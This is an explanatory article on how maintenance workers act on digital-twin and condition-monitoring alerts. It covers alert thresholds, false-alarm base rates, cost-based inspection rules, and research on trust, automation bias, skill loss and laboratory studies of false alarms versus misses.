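# Human-in-the-loop predictive maintenance: how operators act on digital-twin alerts and what can go wrong

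## How a sensor reading becomes a repair

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data on its condition suggest that it will fail. Sensors on a pump, turbine or gearbox measure properties such as vibration and temperature. Software searches the measurements for signs of a developing fault and issues an alert that leaves hours, days or weeks to respond. A worker then decides whether to inspect the machine, repair it, wait or dismiss the alert. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop". It is a loop because the worker's decision and its recorded outcome can become training data for the next version of the software. Some of these systems use a digital twin, a computer model of one particular machine, updated with that machine's sensor data.

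The oldest way to maintain a machine is to run it until it breaks and then repair it. This avoids spending time on healthy equipment, but Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2023), in *State-of-the-art review and synthesis*, list high replacement costs and damage to other parts among its drawbacks. The stoppage can also cost more than the parts. Ismail, Abdelmoti and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Digital Twin-Driven Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering*, cite a cost of €100,000 to €200,000 per day of unplanned downtime.

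The common alternative, long used in American nuclear plants, is to service the machine at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes the plants' routine of periodic testing, calibration and replacement as somewhat successful but costly and labour-intensive. Some of this work is done on parts that would have lasted for years more. Predictive maintenance aims to service the machine neither too early nor too late, and it is worthwhile only if the predictions are good enough and somebody acts on them sensibly.

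### What a digital twin is

The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010 for a simulation that would mirror the life of a particular spacecraft or aircraft. It has since spread to factories, hospitals and cities, and its meaning has broadened. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) says that data from the physical object must update the model, and that the model must in turn inform decisions about the object. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) use a stricter definition in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*. They reserve "digital twin" for a representation that exchanges data with the object automatically in both directions, and call one that people update by hand a digital model and one that receives live data but sends nothing back a digital shadow.

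By that stricter rule, many maintenance "twins" are digital shadows, since the machine changes only when a person works on it. The National Academies' definition fits maintenance better because it allows a person to close the loop between the twin and the machine. Industry uses "twin" at least that loosely.

A twin produces an alert by subtraction. Imhogiemhe, Jus and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin*, designed a twin of a closed water loop with a pump, a control valve, a heat exchanger and a tank. Their simulation takes the pump speed and the valve opening as inputs and calculates four pressures and one flow rate. The difference between a measured value and the calculated one is the residual:

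residual = |measured value − value the twin predicts|

A residual is never zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so someone has to choose a threshold below which residuals are ignored. The team tuned their thresholds by hand, starting from the precision of the sensors and how far each kind of fault moves each reading. They chose 0.02 bar for the pressures and 1 cubic metre per hour for the flow, which is about 6.5% of the pump's rated flow.

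Crossing the threshold shows only that something differs. To find out what, the team trained a classifier on about 306,000 simulated cases in which one property of the loop had changed. It identified the right property in 95% of test cases, but only after the team merged two pump properties that affect all the readings in the same way. A second model estimates the property's new value, and the simulation runs again with that value to check that its output now agrees with the measurements. Because the tests used simulated faults, accuracy on real faults is probably lower than 95%.

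Once the last step puts the new value into the twin, the twin matches the worn machine and the residual disappears, but the wear remains. A worker who watches only for alerts would think the pump was healthy.

### How a twin differs from simpler monitors

A plain threshold monitor compares each reading with a fixed limit, regardless of what the machine is doing. The trade magazine Pumps & Systems describes a power plant where one bearing on a condensate booster pump was at 126°F instead of the expected 110°F or so. No other bearing on the plant's two booster pumps had warmed up, and the gap pointed to restricted cooling water. A fixed limit of, say, 150°F would not have triggered a warning.

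Lowering the limit can cause false alarms. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025), fixed engineering limits produced no critical alerts, while limits set at the 95th percentile of the pump's own readings produced early warnings. But a 95th-percentile limit by definition flags about one reading in twenty, even if the pump is healthy.

Other monitors learn from past sensor data labelled "fault" or "no fault". Idaho National Laboratory built one for the circulating water pumps of a nuclear plant in New Jersey, with a dashboard called VIPER. Three models learned to sort readings into "healthy", "waterbox fouling" (river debris clogging the system) and a specific fault in the pump's diffuser. Such models can identify only the faults they have examples of, and some faults occurred only once in the data from 2009 to 2020. The laboratory also trained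 a model on healthy data alone, hoping it would flag anything unusual. That model detected fouling with moderate success but missed every instance of the diffuser fault.

Engineers can get around the shortage by using physics to simulate faults that have never happened. Idaho National Laboratory's *Hybrid Modeling of a Circulating Water Pump Motor* (2024) lays the technical basis for a digital twin of the motor that drives these pumps.

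The boundary between digital twins and trained models is blurred, since many twins are themselves models trained on past data. A twin differs from a classifier in that it predicts what a particular machine's sensors should read now, rather than naming a fault. Argonne National Laboratory applies the term "data-driven digital twin" to the anomaly detectors already installed in nuclear plants, and reports that utilities have had a less than satisfactory experience with them. Settings sensitive enough to catch faults also gave too many false alarms. Argonne proposes adding physics to address this.

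In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) used simulated oil wells with 15 instruments to test how well classifiers could identify whether an odd reading came from a failing instrument, the weather, tampering or nothing at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored about 0.82 with residuals from a physics-based twin, 0.77 with residuals from a data-driven twin and 0.58 with raw sensor signals. The simulated wells follow much the same equations as the physics-based twin, which must help it, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

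The same experiment gives a good reason to model one particular machine. When the researchers moved the whole system unchanged to a new simulated site, the score fell to 0.15 and false alarms rose to about one every two days. Re-fitting the twin to normal data from the new site brought the score back to 0.83.

That failure also exposes a general weakness of residuals. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes validating a twin, which tests the model against the machine, from detecting a fault, which uses the model to test the machine. Both can start from the same mismatch, so a large residual alone is not enough to tell whether a bearing is worn, a sensor is drifting or the twin is out of date.

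Some systems also estimate remaining useful life, the running time left before failure. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) sorts vibration-based methods for bearings into equations for how damage grows, statistical models and neural networks. In *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance*, Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2026) tested whether large general-purpose models, pretrained on time series from many fields, could replace specialised ones on a standard set of jet-engine records. On their own, the general models performed much worse than the specialised ones. They became competitive, and in some cases better, after the researchers trained small added layers on the engine data and supplied a map of which sensors sit on which connected parts, the kind of knowledge a digital twin stores. Constraining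 the model to follow that map cut the error by only 2.7 to 4.2% compared with letting it relate every sensor to every other.

### One pump bearing, from sensor to work order

In their 2023 review, Ma and colleagues list seven steps that industry standards prescribe for monitoring software: acquire data, prepare them, detect an abnormal state, assess the machine's health, predict its future health, generate advice and present all this to a person. The steps don't cover what happens next, which is easier to follow on a real machine.

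*Early warning of increased vibration on a boiler feed pump* (Mahanyele and Vinyard, 2025) describes a pump that supplies high-pressure water to the boiler of a coal-fired power station. Mahanyele and Vinyard work for GE Vernova, which sells the monitoring software, so this is a success that the vendor chose to publish. Vibration at the pump's inlet bearing rose from 32 to 37 micrometres, several micrometres above the range the twin predicted. Water leaking from the pump's mechanical seal also warmed by 6°C, and the software sent an alert.

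**The operator** runs the pump, usually from a control room, through a human-machine interface (HMI), the screens and controls for monitoring and running equipment. Operators mostly deal with alarms, signals that call for a prompt response, and a rise of five micrometres may never trigger one. An operator who hears of the problem can keep the pump running, reduce the load, switch to a standby pump if there is one, or report the problem to maintenance.

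Operators also cause alerts. For *Scalable Technologies Achieving Risk-Informed Condition-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2021), Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and analysts who look after equipment at two nuclear sites. In many instances, half or more of the alerts and odd readings they saw came from control-room actions, such as changing how a system ran. These were conventional alerts that staff had defined by hand. A twin can avoid some operator-caused alerts, but only if it receives the operator's action as an input, as the water-loop twin receives the valve opening.

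**The analyst** reads the condition data and decides whether to pass an alert on. At the coal plant, this was an engineer employed by the vendor. The analysts whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had no permanent display of the key readings. They picked data sets, plotted them one graph at a time, and shared their findings by printing screens and sending emails. The prototype dashboard based on these interviews shows the main readings side by side, with a classification of "healthy" or "unhealthy". Hovering over the classification shows the measurements that contributed most to it. The operators' log appears next to the graphs, so an analyst can check whether somebody had just changed something. VIPER, the later version, also shows the classification from each of its three models separately. In one of four demonstration cases, two of the three models missed real fouling, so a majority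 vote would have missed it too.

The analyst can dismiss the alert, keep watching, ask for more data or pass it on with a recommendation. Aljumaily and colleagues approach this kind of choice by comparing average costs. In their illustrative example, ignoring a failing instrument costs 10 units, while a maintenance visit costs 1 unit if the instrument is failing and 4 if nothing is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the instrument is failing, and the only alternative is that nothing is wrong, ignoring the alert costs 10*p* on average and a visit costs *p* + 4(1 − *p*). The visit has the lower average cost once *p* exceeds 4/13, or about 31%. The costs are invented, but whenever a missed fault costs much more than a wasted trip, it can be right to act on an alert that is probably wrong.

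At the coal plant, the engineer opened a case, included it in the weekly report to the customer, and recommended checking the detailed vibration data for signs of misalignment.

**The planner** decides when maintenance happens and who does it. A planner typically has the analyst's recommendation, the production schedule, a list of available crew and spare parts, and perhaps an estimate of remaining life, but not the raw signals. The planner can stop the pump today, have it inspected while it runs, wait for the next planned stop, or reject the request. Here the plant's maintenance team first scheduled targeted inspections and then an outage, timed with the plant's operating needs in mind.

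**The technician** inspects the machine and repairs it. Technicians are the only people in the chain who handle the pump, and often the only ones who find out whether the alert was right. They see the parts and the written job instructions, in some plants through an augmented-reality headset that lays text and diagrams over their view of the machine. They can replace the suspect part, adjust it, report that they found nothing wrong, or discover that the fault is elsewhere. At the coal plant, the alert was about vibration at a bearing, and the repair was a new mechanical seal. Afterwards, the bearing's vibration and the seal's temperature both returned to the values that the twin predicted.

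That return is decent evidence that the seal was the cause, but it does not show when the pump would have failed, or whether it would have failed before its next service. GE Vernova estimates the avoided costs at about $122,000, based on average production losses in North America rather than this plant's own accounts.

A **work order** is the record used to request a maintenance job and later to document what the technician found and did. Plants keep work orders in a database called a computerised maintenance management system, along with lists of machines, spare parts and scheduled jobs. An analyst or planner typically opens the order and the technician closes it, often with a code from a menu and a line or two of free text. Staff later rely on that entry to learn what happened. For this pump, "high bearing vibration, replaced mechanical seal" would be accurate. "Bearing fault, repaired"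 would be quicker to write, but it would lead somebody searching the database a year later to count a bearing failure that never happened.

**Retraining** feeds repair records back into the model. The engineers who maintain it, at the plant or at the vendor, match the sensor history with the work orders, which supply the labels. They have probably never seen the pump. They can accept a label, query it, leave the event out, or re-fit the twin to the machine as it is after the repair. The coal plant's pump was an easy case because its readings returned to their earlier level. If the vibration had settled at 34 micrometres, someone would have had to decide whether the pump still had a fault or the twin's baseline needed updating.

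Four human failures matter most in this chain. A worker may ignore a good alert, for example by dismissing the rise to 37 micrometres as noise, and the pump then breaks down in service. A worker may follow a bad alert and shut down a healthy pump, which reduces production and risks mistakes during reassembly. Workers may skip their own checks because no alert has come, while a fault that the software missed gets worse. And a worker may record the outcome wrongly, so the next version of the model learns from an inaccurate record.

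## What theory predicts when alerts are often wrong

A technician who ignores alerts may be careless, or may have noticed that most of them turn out to be false. Telling the difference requires knowing how often a well-made system gives false alarms and how a sensible worker would respond to them. The math of false alarms is the same for any monitor that compares a number with a threshold, including a digital twin. The research on how people respond may apply less well to maintenance, because it comes mostly from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories, where people had seconds or minutes to act rather than days.

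### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes detecting a signal against background noise. For a pump, the signal is a developing fault. In a given week, the system can flag a faulty pump (a hit), fail to flag a faulty pump (a miss), flag a healthy pump (a false alarm) or not flag a healthy pump (a correct rejection).

Errors are unavoidable because the residuals of healthy and faulty pumps overlap. Faulty pumps tend to have larger residuals, but a healthy pump with a noisy sensor can have a larger one than a pump with a slightly worn bearing. Wherever engineers set the alert threshold, some healthy pumps will be above it and some faulty ones below. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

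Only a better separation between the two groups reduces both errors. The theory pictures each group's residuals as a bell curve and measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, a unit of spread. This distance is the system's sensitivity, written *d′*:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty pumps that get an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy pumps that get one. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) built two alarm systems for a simulated quality-control task, one with a *d′* of 2.6 and the other with a *d′* of 1.05.

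Suppose 10 of 1,000 pumps develop a fault in a given week. The system catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50. Its *d′* is about 2.5, close to that of the better of those two systems.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

The crew in this example receives 58 alerts, of which 8 are real, so the precision is 8/58, or about 14%. The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of healthy pumps that trigger an alert, not the share of alerts that are false. Here, 86% of alerts are false because healthy pumps outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1.

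Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* = 0.01, *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, precision is 0.008/0.0575, or 14%. If half the pumps were faulty, the same system's precision would be 94%. Half the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's task were faulty, so alarms in such an experiment can be right far more often than those of an equally sensitive system in a plant.

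Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) make the same point about warnings of danger in general. Even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because the dangerous condition is rare. To reach 50% precision while still catching 8 faults in 10, the pump system would have to flag no more than 8 of the 990 healthy pumps. This would require raising *d′* from 2.5 to about 3.2.

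Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the system is. The system classifies 948 of the 1,000 pumps correctly, or 95%, but a useless system that never gave an alert would classify 990 correctly.

Silence is much more trustworthy than an alert. Of the 942 pumps without an alert, 2 have a fault, or about 0.2%.

### When an alert deserves a check

Low precision does not make an alert worthless, as the comparison of costs for a failing instrument showed. The rule is simpler when every inspection costs the same. If that cost is €500 and finding a fault early avoids a loss of €20,000, an inspection is worth doing when *p* × €20,000 exceeds €500, where *p* is the chance of a fault:

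*p* > inspection cost / loss avoided = 500/20,000 = 2.5%

A 14% chance of a fault easily justifies inspecting the pump after every alert. Inspecting all 58 flagged pumps costs €29,000 and avoids €160,000 in losses. Without monitoring, each pump has a 1% chance of a fault, which is too low to justify a €500 inspection. The alert therefore changes what the crew should do, even though it is usually wrong.

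The rule assumes that the inspection always finds the fault, that the fault would otherwise cause the full loss, and that opening the machine does no harm. If inspections found only half the faults, the threshold would double to 5%. The threshold also depends on the action. If stopping the pump cost €5,000, the threshold for stopping it would be 25%, so a 14% alert would not justify it. The sensible response to a typical alert in this example is to inspect the pump and leave it running.

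The best threshold depends on the same costs. The following figures assume that the residuals follow two bell curves of equal width and that the crew checks every alert.

| Threshold | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision | Weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 198 | 5% | €86,000 |
| As in the example | 8 | 50 | 14% | €131,000 |
| High | 5.6 | 10 | 36% | €105,000 |

The middle threshold is close to the best possible, because a pump that only just crosses it has a fault about 2.7% of the time, slightly above the 2.5% bar. A manager who raised the threshold because "most of these alerts are false" would lose about €26,000 a week. Designers can also set thresholds too low. Wiczorek and Meyer blame the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces on a "fail-safe approach", in which designers choose very low thresholds to minimise misses.

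But if the crew can check only 30 pumps a week and chooses at random among the 58 alerts, it would find 30/58 of the 8 real faults, or about 4. The weekly gain falls to about €68,000. A false alarm now costs more than €500, because it can take up a check that would have found a real fault. The high threshold does better because the crew can check all of its roughly 16 alerts, which include 5.6 faults.

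Better still, the crew could keep the original threshold and start with the largest residuals. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the top 30 pumps would include about 7 of the 8 faults. Real residuals won't follow the curves as closely, but the comparison is a good reason to show workers the size of each residual, not just that it crossed the threshold.

Maintenance alerts also leave operators time to wait for a second reading. If errors in successive weeks were independent, 6.4 faulty pumps and 2.5 healthy ones would trigger alerts two weeks running, and precision would rise to 72%. But waiting would drop 1.6 of the 8 faults and give the others another week to get worse. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a twin that is out of date this week will probably be wrong in the same way next week.

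### Compliance and reliance

Real workers respond to their experience of the system rather than following these calculations as an ideal worker would. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action because it gives none. A technician who inspects a flagged pump is complying, and an operator who skips a round because no pump has been flagged is relying.

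Operators' compliance with alerts should depend on how often alerts are right, and their reliance on silence should depend on how often the absence of an alert correctly indicates no fault. In the pump example, ten more false alarms would cut precision from 14% to 12% but leave the chance of a fault in a silent pump at about 0.2%. One more miss instead would raise that chance by half, to 0.3%, but lower precision only to 12%. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Experiments have since tested how separate these effects are.

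A system like this one should therefore lead workers to doubt its alerts and to assume a pump is healthy when there is no alert. That assumption is mostly justified, but workers can rely on it too much. A pump without an alert has about a 0.2% chance of a fault that would cost €20,000. The expected loss is about €42, so a €500 inspection isn't worthwhile. But a look during a normal round might cost €20, which is still worthwhile if it would reveal the fault.

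Workers learn of a missed fault when the pump breaks down, but only the person who checks the pump, usually a technician, finds out that an alert was false. If nobody tells the analyst, the technician may lose faith in alerts while the analyst keeps sending them.

### Probability matching

Operators who comply less with unreliable alerts may still respond to some of them. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they expected a quarter of alarms to be real, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to either all alarms or none.

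Matching the share of alerts checked to the share that are real is usually a bad strategy, even though it feels like a fair compromise. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as the extreme case of a human tendency to spread choices across options even when this reduces the total reward. If the alerts look alike, each has the same 14% chance of being real, so an operator with good reason to check one has the same reason to check them all.

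In the pump example, a crew that matched would check 14% of the 58 alerts, or about 8. Of those 8 pumps, 14% would have a fault, so the crew would find about one. It would gain about €18,000 a week, compared with €131,000 if it checked every alert. Matching would therefore cost about €113,000 a week and leave seven correctly flagged faults to get worse.

It would also hide the reason. A manager would see a crew with time for 30 inspections doing 8, most of which found nothing, and might conclude that the crew was too large.

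The calculation assumes workers choose alerts at random, which probably underestimates them. If they picked the 8 pumps with the largest residuals, they would find about 4 faults under the bell-curve assumption, as many as a crew checking 30 at random. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment unless we also know which alerts the workers chose.

### Why people follow a system that is wrong

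Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which an operator follows the system's alert, advice or silence when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. Whether a decision counts as over-reliance depends on what the operator could have known at the time. Leaving a pump alone when there is no alert is usually reasonable, and a later breakdown does not by itself make it a mistake. It is over-reliance if the operator could hear the bearing grinding and left the pump alone because no alert had come.

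Some researchers explain over-reliance in terms of attention. Complacency here means checking an automated system too little, and automation bias means giving its output too much weight in a decision. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and propose a single model based on attention. They find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On this account, an analyst who watches 1,000 pumps and also writes reports will look least at the pumps that the software marks as healthy. This can happen even if the analyst is neither lazy nor especially trusting, and it is sensible as long as the analyst still checks those pumps sometimes.

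Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a worker fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a worker acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, for example by replacing a bearing although a hand-held vibration meter shows no fault.

The other main psychological account concerns trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude of expecting something to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, which means rejecting a useful system.

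Lee and See say that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as calibration on average. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so a worker with poor resolution treats a 3% alert and a 60% alert alike. Specificity is whether workers trust the right part of the system at the right time. Workers had reason to trust the nuclear plant's model somewhat on fouling, which it detected moderately well, but not on diffuser faults, all of which it missed. Trust in a twin should also fall after an overhaul that changes how a pump runs, and recover once engineers have re-fitted the twin.

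Trust also reinforces itself, because people who trust a system use it and see what it can do, while people who distrust it may never find out. According to Lee and See, a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely entirely on the automation and another to do everything by hand. In the pump example, a new technician has a 48% chance of finding nothing in the first five inspections, even though every alert is worth inspecting.

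Lee and See also distinguish trust based on a system's record from trust based on knowing how it works or what its designers built it for. The second kind may matter more in plants than laboratory work suggests. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) found that understanding the automation was the strongest dimension of British railway signallers' trust in automatic route-setting, ahead of its reliability. The route-setting had to be highly reliable to be in service, so the result may not hold for a system with 14% precision.

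### How automation can wear away skill

A worker can pay full attention, trust the system exactly as much as it deserves, and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains how automation could cause this. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, including stepping in when something unusual happens. That takes skill, which people keep by using it, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated process may in effect have become inexperienced.

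According to Bainbridge, fine control of a process deteriorates without practice. Knowledge becomes harder to recall the less often a person uses it, and it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state, which someone called in suddenly does not have. Some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build this picture.

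Supervising the system closely does not solve the problem. Research on vigilance shows even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not ensure they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also asks how a person can judge whether the software's decisions are right if the company installed it because it judges better than people do.

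Bainbridge was writing about process control, where a fault could leave operators seconds or minutes to take over. A bearing that will last three more weeks leaves time to work out the state of the plant or call a specialist, so fine control and quick recall matter less, but diagnosis matters just as much. An analyst who has read only the software's diagnoses for five years may not recognise a misaligned shaft in the raw vibration data.

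Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Updating a digital twin can hide wear in a similar way, as with the water loop, and the worker then needs enough skill to notice the problem without an alert.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who write about chatbots and similar software, accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Reading vibration data is also a narrow skill, but a system that misses two faults in ten is much less reliable than a calculator, and a mistake can cost €20,000.

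Another objection is that this research treats people as the weak part. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers in the field tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. The pump example supports this objection. Engineers at two nuclear sites said that control-room actions often caused half or more of their alerts. Suppose that half of the 50 false alarms had such a cause, and that analysts who knew the plant dismissed them. A manager counting ignored alerts would see those analysts as the problem, but with only 33 alerts left, precision would rise to 24%, and a crew checking 30 would find about 7 faults instead of 4.

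### Where the theories disagree

These accounts overlap, and several may be true of the same worker. They differ most clearly on what should help. Suppose a plant tells its workers that 14% of alerts are real. According to the trust account, this is good practice because it brings trust into line with the system's capability. But a worker who believes the figure and matches it by checking 14% of alerts will find one fault in eight. Perfectly calibrated trust would then produce nearly the worst result. To do better, the worker also needs to know the costs, or needs an instruction to check every alert.

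If engineers instead improve the twin until false alarms are rare, operators should comply with alerts more often, but Bainbridge's argument implies that they would lose practice. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Fifty fruitless inspections a week are expensive, but they keep technicians familiar with healthy pumps. Busy analysts would probably also pay less attention, since they would have little reason to double-check a system that is nearly always right.

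While the system is running, workers who miss faults because their attention is elsewhere look the same as workers who have lost the skill to find them. Switching the system off for a week would separate the two explanations. Inattentive workers should improve once they have to read the raw data again, but workers who have lost the skill would do badly, and a lighter workload would not help them much.

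Researchers also disagree about whether people have one kind of trust in a system or two. If there is only one, any error should damage both compliance and reliance. But if compliance and reliance are separate, a plant could fix its false alarms and still have operators who rely too much on silence. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust, but that misses affect reliance in some other way. On this view, trust matters when people face an obvious choice and recognise the risk of not depending on the system. An alert presents such a choice, but people usually don't make a decision when the system is silent.

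Finally, trust may matter only in comparison with self-confidence. The "confidence versus trust" hypothesis predicts that people do a task themselves when they trust their own judgment more than the system's, and otherwise follow the system. An experienced technician would then ignore alerts that a novice follows. So would a technician whose skill had faded but whose confidence had not, with less reason to. Wiczorek and Meyer tested the hypothesis on 80 students and found that greater trust went with greater reliance on the system, but self-confidence had no effect. They suspect that people treat the system as a teammate and divide the work with it, even when one of the two is better at the job.

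## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed faults

In a laboratory, researchers decide in advance when an aid will be wrong, so they can test these predictions directly. The aids in the experiments below were scripts, not digital twins. They showed a cue or sounded an alert and were correct on a fixed share of trials. This difference matters little for how people respond to a false alarm, because a worker with a twin may also see only the alert. It matters more for how people learn, because scripted errors usually come at random. A twin's errors can cluster, for example after an overhaul, and an experienced worker might learn when to expect them.

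### People underuse good aids and overuse poor ones

Wiczorek and Meyer had their 80 students sort pictures of vertical bars into intact and faulty products by length. The students earned ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each error. They worked alone at first, then with one of two aids. Both aids showed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass" one second after each picture appeared, but one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%.

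On their own, the students performed better than the poor aid and worse than the good one, so they would have done best by copying the good aid and ignoring the poor one, but they did neither. The last column of the table converts *d′* into a rough share of correct decisions, assuming people were equally prone to both kinds of error.

| Who decided | *d′* | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
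| Good aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with good aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with good aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Poor aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with poor aid, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |

Without feedback after each decision on whether they had been right, the good aid improved the students' performance so little that the gain could have been chance. Feedback closed most of the gap. It did not help students with the poor aid, who would have done better to ignore the aid. The students who received no feedback in the main test had received it on 80 practice decisions with the aid, so a short training course before a system goes live may not be enough.

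Feedback changed what the students did, but not how much they said they trusted the aid. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) reports a similar split. Participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the aid's accuracy changed from block to block. Their performance followed the aid's accuracy, but their trust did not. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the correlation between trusting an aid and following its advice was 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. To find out whether workers use alerts well, it is therefore better to record how workers respond to them than to survey their trust.

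Feedback is cheap in a laboratory because the computer already knows the answer, whereas in a plant someone has to inspect the pump first.

How much an aid helps also depends on how hard the task is without it. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 36 students, who judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, no better than guessing. In the first experiment, each student used one aid per session. The more accurate aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point over working alone, which could have been chance, and the less accurate aid slowed people down. In the second experiment, which mixed the aids at random, the more accurate aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes. Neither aid made a significant difference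 on easy shapes.

The students in the first experiment were less accurate when the good aid was wrong than when it was right. The coin-toss aid's errors had no such effect, presumably because the students had learned to disregard it. Before this analysis, the researchers removed four students who were right less than half the time when the good aid gave wrong advice about a difficult shape. They took these low scores as a sign that the students were not engaged, but over-reliance on the aid would produce the same scores, so the experiment may understate over-reliance.

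### Telling people the false-alarm rate

Plants can't easily give workers feedback on every alert, but they can tell workers how often alerts are false. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested the effect of doing so in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), with 70 people from a Canadian university who searched sonar images for naval mines. Half the images contained a mine. An aid drew a rectangle around each suspected mine. It had two settings and was right on 83% of images at both. Per 100 images, the low setting gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the high setting gave 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Everyone used both settings, but the researchers told only half the participants the false-alarm rate.

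Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more, by about the same amount at both settings. Their readiness to report a mine also stayed steady. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did, although they didn't know its setting had changed.

Knowing the rate did not make participants more accurate. After some practice, they were right on 84% of images without the aid and 81% to 82% with it. The aid alone was about as accurate as they were.

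The effect on trust was small, and it may not carry over to maintenance. Even at the high setting, 45 of the aid's 57 alerts were real, a precision of 79%. If only 1% of the images had contained a mine, precision would have been about 4% at that setting and 6% at the other. Telling a technician that 24% of healthy pumps will trigger an alert is quite different from saying that 96% of alerts will be false, although both can be true of the same system. Knocton and colleagues tested only the first kind of statement, so their experiment does not show whether workers who hear the second would start matching their response rate to the share of alerts that are real.

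### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms and missed faults directly. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge. Checking the gauge took mental arithmetic, such as working out whether 5,975 was within 800 of 5,500. The students had to press a key when a reading was outside the range, which counted as a system failure.

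One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. Half of the 80 trials included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

| Aid | *d′* | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
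| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students were slower and less accurate with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms and only 35% of its false ones, so they were checking the gauge rather than ignoring the alerts. Checking took them about a second, which could matter in a cockpit but not in maintenance. For maintenance, the more useful finding is that false alarms led people to check, and that the check often failed to catch a false alarm.

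The experiment also tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. But false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet even on trials with no alert, their joystick control was worse than that of the perfect aid's users, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

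Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the system as a whole. In a plant it could be the other way round, since everyone hears about a breakdown but often only the technician knows that an alert was false.

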